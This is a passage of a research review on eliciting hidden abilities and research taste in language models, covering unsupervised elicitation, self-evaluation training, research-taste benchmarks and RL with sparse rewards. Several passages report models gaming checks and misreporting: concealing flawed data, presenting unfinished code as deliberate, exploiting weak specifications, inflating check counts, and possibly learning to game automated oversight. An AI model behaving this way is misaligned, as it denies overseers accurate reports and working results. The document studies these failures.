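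With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about another ten percentage points. The unsupervised methods gained less, and usually nothing, or their accuracy fell to near chance. This is probably because a long training run teaches a model new things, which requires correct labels.

### Why agreement among labels can point to the truth

It may seem odd that a model could become more accurate with nobody telling it what is right. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain it by the model's earlier training. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, a_2, \dots$ to questions $s_1, s_2, \dots$ as the logarithm of their joint probability:

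$$\log P(a_1 \mid s_1) + \log P(a_2 \mid s_2;\, s_1, a_1) + \dots$$

Each answer in a coherent set is easier to predict from the ones before it, so the whole set has a short description. Preferring short descriptions is a standard way to avoid fitting noise. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods of this type, the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from measuring description length with the distribution closest to the one that produced the data. In practice, that means using a pretrained model. ICM optimises a quantity closely related to this length, and bootstrapping approximates it.

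Their proof assumes that a developer also has some correct labels, and they offer only a conjecture about when the method works without any. But the proof makes clear that the information comes from pretraining, so coherence should help where the text a model was trained on points towards the truth and fail where that text is consistently misleading. Researchers have also tried ICM on moral questions, where it isn't obvious what a correct label would be. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies it to three sets of moral judgements, and *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses it to generate examples of particular groups' values.

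### Three conditions that real data would bring

The original tasks were favourable because about half the claims were true, every claim had an answer, and no other feature of the data stood out more than whether a claim was true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these advantages one at a time.

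The researchers used bootstrapping instead of ICM, which takes a lot of compute. They also tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels by looking for a direction in those signals that separates each claim followed by "yes" from the same claim followed by "no". The researchers trained another probe on labels from a very easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, hoping that the same direction would mark true claims in other tasks.

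One test added a distraction more noticeable than the truth. Each item in the mathematics data contained a right and a wrong solution, and a remark that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. They lost less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of tense, so the drop depends on how noticeable the distraction is to the model.

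Asking clearly for a property in the prompt was not enough to make the labels track it. For a set of statements by politicians and other public figures, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. For comments on news sites, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

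When failures are rare, most of the available training examples are harmless. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of computer commands, a few of which downloaded and ran malware. They measured how often each method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, where guessing would score 50%. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers, which used none of those examples, scored above 75%. It reached 87% on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% on the 8-billion-parameter one.

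Imbalanced training data did not always hurt the probes. On mathematics, some probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers, but they did much worse when every solution was right.

**Questions the model can't settle.** Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the politics. If $G$ and $P$ are the two sets of scores, they measure this by

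$$\frac{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are the average scores. If a method is equally confident about both, with the same average, the result is 50%. If the political scores have only a tenth of the variance, it is 91%. Every unsupervised or easy-task method scored below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well. According to a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

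This last condition matters most for research. Many questions about which direction to pursue can't be answered from anything the model has learned, and a judge that gives confident scores anyway would reward proposals for matching its biases.

### Combining several judges

Canavan and colleagues hoped that if truth wasn't the most noticeable distinction in the data, it might be one of the others. They built ensembles of up to 256 probes, some pointing in random directions and some along the directions in which the model's signals vary most. They weighted the probes by how often they agreed with the rest of the ensemble or how well they did on the number-comparison task. They also trained a single probe on CCS and the easy task together.

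Ensembles built from the main directions of variation were the only methods that followed accuracy instead of politics on the political statements, but they did not do so on the news comments. With 99% or 100% safe training data, neither the ensembles nor the combined probe exceeded 75% at finding malicious commands. Easy-task training alone had reached 87% with the larger model, so adding an unsupervised method to it made the result considerably worse.

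All these tests used models that answered without reasoning first, and none fine-tuned the model, so ICM with fine-tuning might do better. A newer model that reasons before answering might also be harder to distract with a professor's opinion. But a developer would have trouble finding out, because the methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, and without those labels a judge that has learned the wrong thing looks the same as one that works.

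### Teaching a model to predict its judge

In ICM, the model judges without seeing anyone else's judgements. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan et al., 2026) instead examines whether a model can predict the scores that another model will give its answers. A model that can do this could pick the best of its own attempts, or pass a hard question to a stronger model, without calling a judge each time.

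They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer open-ended requests and then rate each answer from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 rated the same answers. If the two sets of ratings differ by $m$ points on average, the calibration score is

$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{9}\right)^2.$$

Before any training, with only a few examples in the prompt, the base model scored between 0.50 (an error of roughly 2.6 points) and 0.70 (roughly 1.5 points) on three benchmarks. On a fourth set of requests, GPT-5.4's rating was among the model's five most probable ratings 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

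Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability was largely there already, but beating random ratings is weak evidence for this. If the judge gave every answer 7, random ratings would be wrong by 3.1 points on average, whereas a model that always gave 8 would be wrong by only one. The base model may have done something similar. In both examples that the paper prints in full, it gave itself the same five ratings of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, even though one of the answers wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle and the judge gave it 2 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness. The base model was also best calibrated on the benchmark where the judge's ratings were highest, as we would expect if it simply rated its answers highly.

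Their training method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), alternates two phases:

1. RL rewards the model both for answers that GPT-5.4 rates highly and for predicting the ratings accurately. Quality counts for 70% of the reward and calibration for 30%.
2. The program takes answers from the first phase, replaces the model's ratings with GPT-5.4's, and fine-tunes the model on the ratings alone. The text of the answers stays in the prompt but doesn't count towards the loss, so this phase doesn't train the model to write differently.

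The fine-tuning examples cover low, medium and high ratings about equally where possible. Otherwise the model could do well by always guessing near the middle.

| Benchmark | Calibration before | After RL alone, about 5,000 requests | After SEE, 160 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| WildBench | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

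The trained model no longer rated everything alike. It rated its own unremarkable answer about a program that kept crashing 5 for both helpfulness and correctness, while the judge gave 5 and 4. Calibration improved even when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated the answers instead, so the model had learned more than the habits of a single judge. The same method worked on Llama-3-8B, which started with worse calibration and improved more.

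This is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than it looks from the small number of requests, because the model received a lot of feedback on each one. It wrote eight answers to each of the 160 requests in each of 15 rounds, so GPT-5.4 rated about 19,200 answers on five qualities each. That is only a quarter of the ratings used by RL alone, but it is enough to teach a model a good deal about how a judge behaves.

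### Predicting a judge and being right

A model that perfectly predicts a judge's verdicts is only as accurate as the judge. If the judge picks the better of two research proposals 60% of the time, the model will also be right 60% of the time. SEE measures agreement only with language models, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it against human preferences.

Checking with other judges helps only if they make different mistakes. But Yu and colleagues found that length or a confident tone can mislead many models at once. A model trained by SEE could learn to predict high marks for those features, and the RL phase would then reward it for using them. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could help a model anticipate and game automated oversight.

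ICM does not copy a particular judge, and its labels for mathematics and blog authors agreed with facts it had not been given. That is better evidence of real judgement than predicting GPT-5.4's ratings. But its success depended on the truth being the most noticeable pattern in the data. A participant in the forum discussion of the paper suggested that the important test is a case where a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else. The remark about the professor comes fairly close to that case, and it misled most of the simpler methods.

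A developer could apply ICM to research taste by writing claims such as "Idea A is more promising than idea B". The rule against contradictions would still work, and the search would probably find a coherent set of labels. But the labels might reflect how fashionable an idea's topic is or how fluently the idea is described. The developer could include pairs of old ideas whose results are known, which would provide an easier task to train on and some way to notice this error. The jump from 67% to 87% with a larger model suggests that judgement learned on easy tasks may carry over better as models improve, although that result comes from a single test on computer commands.

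## How well current models judge open-ended research

Two benchmarks test research taste directly, and their results seem to conflict. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models guessed which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Two months later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments well enough to match the best human experts' results with less than half the computation.

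### Picking the better proposal

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements that a researcher had marked as strongly confident. The benchmark keeps only pairs that one confident researcher scored at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals, and one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels.

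The 77% human estimate is rough. In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore compared the label with separate scores from people who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller. Four proposals also each appear in ten pairs. On the 52 pairs that include none of these four, the human estimate falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap between them shrinks from 17 points to 8.

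The sample of 92 pairs is small enough for luck to matter. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed at random and independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. The better evidence that Fable 5 has some ability to judge proposals is that its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score one proposal at a time. Both results come from the same pairs, so they are not independent.

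Newer models did not consistently score higher. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, also from July 2026, each scored 48%.

### Choosing the next experiment

TasteVal has eight tasks from AI development. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that models cannot train on them, but they published one that they did not use. The goal of that task is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, measured by how well a small model trained on the selection predicts held-out text.

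The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a fixed second model, Opus 4.8, codes and runs it and reports a score. This separates research taste from programming skill. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same rules after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

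The main measure is the compute multiplier,

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)},$$

where $C(s)$ is the number of chip hours needed to reach a score $s$, and $s$ is the final score of whichever run ended lower. If the expert finishes at some score after 40 hours and the model passes it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differ enormously between tasks and there are only eight.

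The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But their final scores, measured against the expert's final score, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

The two trends can differ because scores usually flatten towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert works for 40 hours but reaches 95% of their final score after 20. A model whose score is about 5% higher throughout will match the expert's final result at 20 hours, giving it a multiplier of 2. The three-month doubling therefore describes how quickly models reach a given result, while the quality of their best results is improving much more slowly.

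Foresight has also improved slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the scores of earlier experiments from the same run, then asked them to predict the next score. The models have closed about half of the gap between naively guessing that the score won't change and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they won't close 90% of it until October 2030. This suggests that much of the recent gain comes from using results well after seeing them, although small improvements in foresight could add up over a long run of experiments.

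### Why both results could be right

| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Pick the better of two written proposals | Design a series of experiments on a set problem |
| Feedback | None | A score after each submission |
| Sample | 92 pairs from 50 proposals | 8 tasks, usually six runs each |
| Grading | One confident researcher's opinion | Measured performance on hidden data |
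| Human comparison | Estimated agreement among researchers | Best of at least two experts per task |

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback by making "messy" versions of four tasks. The model knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and it received no scores as it worked. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had seen scores as they worked, so they might also have done worse on the messy versions.

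The models partly made up for the missing scores by building their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data that might resemble the hidden data. A model choosing between two proposals in TASTE can't do this, because it can't run either project. Lack of feedback could therefore hurt performance much more in TASTE than the halving suggests.

TasteVal also does not test how well models choose problems. Each task has a clear goal that the program can usually score in under ten minutes, and success did not require a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions by comparing them with published work. None of these solutions or the human ones contained an invented component. Most human solutions and most solutions from the more efficient model runs combined existing methods. An expert might therefore score lower than Opus 5.5 on these tasks and still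 be much better at seeing that a field needs a new method.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with papers that researchers published in 2026, in four areas of computer science. The agents fell well short of the human communities, and the gap was larger for concrete approaches than for broad directions. This suggests that models' weakness isn't limited to choosing what to study, but extends to planning experiments. However, the comparison measures how closely proposals resemble what people went on to do, which doesn't establish whether they were worth doing.

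The difference in grading may matter as much as the difference in tasks. TasteVal scores a model on what its experiments achieved, whereas TASTE scores it on how well it predicts someone's opinion. The scores could diverge even if both tests used the same projects. They also use different units, so a multiplier of 2.3 and an accuracy of 60% don't contradict each other. Together, the results are good evidence that models can now search efficiently when they get a clear score, but weak evidence about how well they judge without one.

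### How hard anyone has tried to raise the scores

A low score on TASTE could mean that models lack the ability or that nobody has drawn it out. Baig and colleagues varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning but did not train any model on the task. Showing the models the researchers' scoring instructions raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60%. Adding examples of the researchers' past scores helped Moonshot's Kimi K3 reach 66% but lowered Opus 5's score from 51% to 41%. With so many combinations of model and prompt, a few would do well by luck. The models' explanations also showed that they used the examples to find crude rules, such as which techniques a particular reviewer liked.

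One failure clearly came from how the models approached the task. The instructions said to judge each idea on its merits and not on how well it answered the question, but when both proposals answered the same question, models often judged them by how well they answered it. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. However, Fable 5 rose only from 31% to 47%, which is roughly chance, so correcting the mistake did not reveal any skill at judging these pairs.

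Baig and colleagues also report a less prominent result that is better evidence of hidden ability. They separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own choices of the better proposal. In making those choices, the models favoured whichever proposal they considered more important, and their views on importance barely matched the researchers' preferences. The models seem to have had useful information about novelty that they did not use. A prompt that gave novelty more weight might raise their scores, but it would need to be tested on new pairs, since the pattern came from searching through these 92.

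In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the test under-elicits both the researchers and Fable 5. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote relatively little and could not search the web. A person or model with an hour and access to the literature might judge many proposals differently.

Jaffe and Sherburn gave Opus 5 much more time to think by making it keep writing between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict results and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, about as much as 1.4 months of progress on the recent trend, and the runs cost 53% more. The confidence interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no effect. But an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert,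 and nobody has tested what a model could do with the expert's budget.

### A Greek exercise that Opus 4.6 could almost do

The forum post *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, from spring 2026, shows how hard it is to tell a missing ability from a hidden one. Claude Opus 4.6 made mistakes in a fill-in-the-blank exercise from early in an Ancient Greek textbook, but could get it right with some prodding. The post invited readers to get the correct answers from the model, accents included, without knowing any Greek themselves.

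About 20 attempts at the exercise failed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent roughly $100 having teams of agents work through it and review their answers, once with a lot of computation and once with less, and both runs got it wrong. Anthropic then released Opus 4.7, which solved the exercise in one attempt. Nothing else had worked, according to the follow-up, *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*.

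Opus 4.6's response to prodding suggests that it had learned enough Greek, despite its failed attempts. But a person who knows the answers can give some of them away by asking "are you sure?" only when something is wrong. Opus 4.7's success doesn't show whether the old model had learned enough, because Anthropic may have taught the new one more Greek, or trained it to check its work more carefully and so use what the old one had already learned. A reader who commented on the *retrospective* found that both models still receive accented Greek letters in small pieces, which rules out a change in how the letters are split as the explanation.

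This is a single exercise, but it had an answer key, so everyone could see which attempts failed. A prompt that drew out better judgement of research proposals might go unnoticed, because proposals have no answer key.

### When training rewards looking good

Training itself can hide an ability when graders can't tell careful work from work that only looks careful.

Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) reports behaviour that fits this explanation. Its observations come mostly from his own work with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large or hard-to-check projects. In one case, he asked an agent to build a set of multi-step reasoning questions, and the questions it wrote gave away one of the intermediate answers. The agent mentioned no problem when he asked to see some of the data and it presented a neat sample, but it found the flaw immediately when he asked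 whether there were any issues.

In another case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they checked had changed, and in its summary the model presented the leftover code as a deliberate choice. On conceptual and writing tasks, where no program can check the result, it seemed to him that models often barely tried.

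Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but write-ups that exaggerated their results sometimes fooled the reviewer. Runs that cheated could look better than runs that had made more progress. The same problem would undermine any attempt to measure hidden ability by having one model grade another.

Greenblatt observed the behaviour but only suspects its cause, which is that training rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning the omission. He calls the lack of effort on hard-to-check work a form of under-elicitation, though he acknowledges that he often can't tell whether a model is unwilling or unable. His clearest example of an unused ability is the agent that found the flaw as soon as he asked. His way of working also makes such failures more common than they are in ordinary use. He gave about a 70% chance that the specific problems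 he saw would be much smaller within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree.

*Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun also on Redwood's blog, illustrates the same mechanism with an invented example. In 2032, a model called Requiem makes excellent forecasts for the next month, but its three-month forecasts are polished and wrong. During training, its developers could wait to see whether short forecasts came true, but they scored longer ones immediately, based on how convincing they seemed. This taught Requiem to make impressive long forecasts even though it could have made good ones. No one has shown that a real model behaves this way.

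As a remedy, Arun proposes breaking a long forecast into short ones. In August, the model predicts what it will forecast in September. In September, it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the event. If $p_t$ is the answer at step $t$, training penalises the difference between $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$, and at the last step the difference between the forecast and what happened. Each answer gets a score within a month, but the whole chain still depends on the real outcome.

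The model has to believe that the later scoring will take place, and biases can build up along the chain. If each forecast in a chain of three includes the next one's bias and adds two percentage points of its own, the first could be six points too high until training corrects it. The method also needs a true outcome at the end. Arun gives the example of predicting which technique for finding hidden flaws in AI systems will work best. If the final score comes from test models with deliberately planted flaws, the forecaster is rewarded for naming the technique that best finds planted flaws, even if that technique would miss real ones.

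### Judges who share the same mistakes

A benchmark based on expert opinion is reliable only if the experts are mostly right. Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts are wrong in consistent ways about much of alignment research, so a model trained to win their approval will learn their errors. Review also raises the share of errors that are hard to catch. Suppose a model's drafts contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. Nine of each will survive, so the share of subtle errors rises from 10% to 50%. Training the model on the reviewers' verdicts raises that share further.

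Their paper also explains why more evidence may not help. For example, ten research papers might each support the claim that a new model is safe, and each might have a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all rest on one shared assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. Judging how far a set of results depends on the same assumptions is itself an open-ended task, and Bowkis and colleagues expect both people and models to do it badly. In physics, further experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but the researchers point out that a mistaken judgement about a dangerous AI system could cause harm before anyone discovers the mistake.

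The same problem affects what a score on TASTE can mean. If two judges are each right with probability $q$ and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

If researchers are equally accurate and make independent errors, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match their labels 87% of the time. But suppose all the researchers overrate proposals on a fashionable topic, which misleads them on 30 pairs out of 100, and they judge the other 70 correctly. They would agree every time, but a perfect judge would match only 70% of their labels. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't determine how often a perfect judge would match the labels.

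Baig and colleagues recorded why the researchers disagreed in 129 cases, which gives some idea of how good their judgements were. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time would fix many of these. The largest group, at 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Running the experiment could settle many of those disagreements. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment can settle directly.

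Later outcomes are not always a better standard than opinions for testing a model's judgment. *TastyBench*, a research update from December 2025, had models predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure of a project's worth. TasteVal's scores are much more trustworthy, but they exist only because a program can measure the results of its tasks within minutes.

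## Why progress on open-ended tasks could look absent and then sudden

If a researcher asks each new model for project ideas and never finds one good enough to use, the ideas may still be getting steadily better. Judging them only as usable or not would miss that improvement. Alternatively, the ability may really be stuck because the model succeeds too rarely for training to have anything to reinforce. In that case, the ability could improve quickly once the model succeeds a little more often.

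Either way, the researcher would see no progress for years and then a jump. A finer measurement would reveal progress early if the yes-or-no judgement had been hiding it, but not if training had stalled, because there would be little progress to find.

### Three years of attempts at one experiment

In 2026 a researcher looked for hidden progress by asking 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code that would reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. Each model had three attempts.

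In the experiment, two players debate which handwritten digit an image shows. The judge is a small neural network trained to recognise digits from only six pixels. The players take turns revealing pixels of the image, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and after six pixels the judge picks a winner. The players choose their pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game, and are not trained.

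The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met. GPT-3 lost track of the task almost at once. GPT-3.5 defined the digit classifier correctly but made other mistakes, such as having the players choose pixels at random. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest parts. The first model to build a real search and a real debate was o1, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly right but had subtle errors. One program left out a minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two players cooperate.

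Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6. Someone who recorded only whether the program was correct would have seen almost nothing but failures and then a new ability, even though the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

### How a steady gain becomes a jump

If a task has $n$ requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability $p$, it meets all of them with probability

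$$p^n.$$

With 14 requirements, that gives:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 | Chance of a full success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% | 13% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% | 54% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% | 87% |

Raising the chance of meeting each requirement from 50% to 80% increases the average number met by more than four, but hardly changes the rate of full success. Raising it from 80% to 95% increases the average by only two, but makes full success about 11 times as likely.

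The jump depends on the requirements being fairly independent. If a model always met all 14 or none, its success rate would equal $p$ and rise from 80% to 95%. The requirements in real programs fall between these two cases, since a model that never builds the search will fail every requirement that depends on it.

Something similar can happen without a list of requirements. Suppose the quality of a model's research ideas follows a bell curve, and a researcher would use only ideas at least three standard deviations above the current average. Out of every 50 ideas, the current model would produce an average of 0.07 usable ones. If the average quality rises by one standard deviation with each new model, the next three models would produce about 1, 8 and 25. A researcher could easily miss the first improvement, even though it is as large as the other two.

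### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed many abilities that small language models lacked and large ones had, and called them emergent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the choice of score. GPT-3 models of increasing size seemed to improve suddenly at arithmetic when only exact answers counted, but improved smoothly when the score counted how many symbols were wrong.

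Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the correct option first. With larger test sets, even the small models did better than chance at arithmetic, an ability the original tests had been too small to detect.

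Wei answered that an exact match is often what people care about, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong. A later result suggests that some jumps don't come from scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain level and then began to rise, even with continuous scores.

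Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a score needn't mean a jump in ability, but some abilities may still have a real starting point. The dispute was about base models of different sizes, whereas the models in the debate experiment also differ in post-training. Of the 12 models, o1 was the first to build the search and also the first that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, so part of the rise in requirements met may have been a real jump in ability.

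### Does this apply to research ideas?

The debate experiment is a single task, and one person chose its requirements. Its answer was also published, so anyone who understands the original paper can check whether a program trains the judge on six pixels, and later models may have been trained on the paper or someone's code for it.

Nobody has a comparable list for a good research idea. A proposal can be clear, feasible and new but not worth a year's work. Even in the debate experiment, a program missing the minus sign could meet nearly every requirement and produce a worthless result. A high partial score is useful evidence only if later models will probably fix the remaining faults.

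The researcher also concludes that a task may look uncheckable today partly because the attempts at it are so bad. In 2023, this task would have looked impossible to use for RL, because the attempts were so far from correct that a checker could not have told them apart. Once models wrote partly working programs, a checker could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones.

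This could be true of some research work, such as designing an experiment to answer a given question, but it seems less likely to be true of choosing the question. People disagree about which research directions are promising even when they compare proposals by other experts, so better attempts wouldn't remove the difficulty.

### When every attempt fails

The kind of RL that DeepSeek used learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that most existing methods provably can't learn from questions that a model always gets wrong or always gets right. People therefore have to keep producing questions of suitable difficulty for each new model.

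With 16 attempts in a group, the chance that at least one succeeds depends heavily on the success rate:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 attempts, or 63 groups, on average to get one success, whereas at 10% most groups contain at least one.

Learning can then start slowly and speed up. Suppose, for illustration, that each group containing a success doubles the model's success rate. Starting from 0.1%, the model needs about 119 groups on average to reach 1.6%, but only 11 more to reach 51%. A developer who stopped after 100 groups would probably conclude that the model couldn't learn the task.

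*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) explains that some versions of the algorithm discard groups in which every attempt scores the same. This keeps useless groups out of the update, but the model still has to write all the failed attempts, and discarding them doesn't make a success more likely.

Pretraining, a better prompt or a few demonstrations can each raise a success rate from 0.1% to 1%. That increase could make a task trainable without looking like much progress on its own.

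### Giving credit for part of a task

A developer can also change what counts as success. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to use typed commands for long computer tasks, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program's history. Many of the training tasks were too hard for the model to finish. If they had rewarded only finished tasks, an agent that did half the work would have scored the same as one that did nothing.

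Each task came with a set of automatic checks, so they rewarded the agent for the number $P$ that it passed:

$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

The score is based on the number of checks passed rather than the share, because harder tasks had more checks. Passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 on an easy one earns 0.1.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks, each of which an agent must finish to get credit, the model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. It had reached 56.2% by the tenth of about 110 training steps. This fast start suggests that much of the early gain came from ability the model already had.

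An earlier run that rewarded only complete success rose from 43.8% to 47.2%. That run used different training tasks, started from a weaker version of the model, and lacked a pretrained critic (a second network that predicts how well an attempt will end), so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from partial credit. T1 also made only one attempt per task and compared the result with the critic's prediction, so it didn't have quite the same problem as training on a group of 16 identical failures.

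Partial credit also has risks. In experiments with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues saw agents drag out their work to pass more checks. Tan gave a model a reward of 0.1 for a program that ran and 1 for one that a computer could also prove correct. The average reward on new problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had learned to exploit badly written specifications, which a program could provably meet without doing what the problem asked. After Tan removed the weak specifications and let the model revise its work, the share of programs proved correct rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

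Even a graded score can miss progress. In the T1 run, the average training reward stopped rising after about 50 steps, but the share of benchmark tasks the agent finished kept rising. Yang and colleagues think the agent was by then passing different checks rather than more of them.

### Making the problem easier

Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cog-DRIFT*, kept the all-or-nothing reward and changed the questions. They collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts, then rewrote each one in easier forms:

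1. a choice of four answers;
2. a choice of ten answers;
3. a blank to fill in, with part of the answer showing, such as "1_ _" for 101;
4. the original question.

Each problem moved to the next form once the model got it right at least half the time. The model had to work towards the answer and write it out, because an option's letter alone didn't count.

Accuracy on the original hard problems rose from zero to 10.1% for Qwen and to 8.6% for a small Llama model. Each model's average on five other tests rose by about 4 points. Chen and colleagues call the original questions open-ended because the model writes its own answer, but every question had a known correct answer.

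Multiple-choice questions give RL right and wrong answers to compare, but many of the right ones are lucky guesses. Before training, Qwen got 33.8% of the four-option questions right, and guessing would get 25%. If it either knew an answer or guessed blindly, it knew about 12% of the answers, and roughly two-thirds of its correct answers were guesses. This may be one reason why fine-tuning on four-option questions alone helped less than fine-tuning on the blanks.

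Ordinary RL on the same hard problems raised Qwen's accuracy on them to 6.4% but left Llama's at zero. Qwen's gain suggests that it was already able to solve some of the problems, even though it had failed each one 64 times. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 46.9% to 31.9% with ordinary RL but rose to 51.7% with Cog-DRIFT.

With 128 attempts at each problem, the new method also let Qwen solve one more AIME problem out of 30 on each exam, which is weak evidence that Qwen gained an ability the base model lacked.

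Chen and colleagues report that other researchers have turned ordinary web text into multiple-choice and fill-in questions in the same way. A developer could do this with published research, for example by asking which of four experiments a team ran next. The model would practise predicting what researchers did, which is easier to score than judging whether they should have done it.

### Stepping stones the model makes for itself

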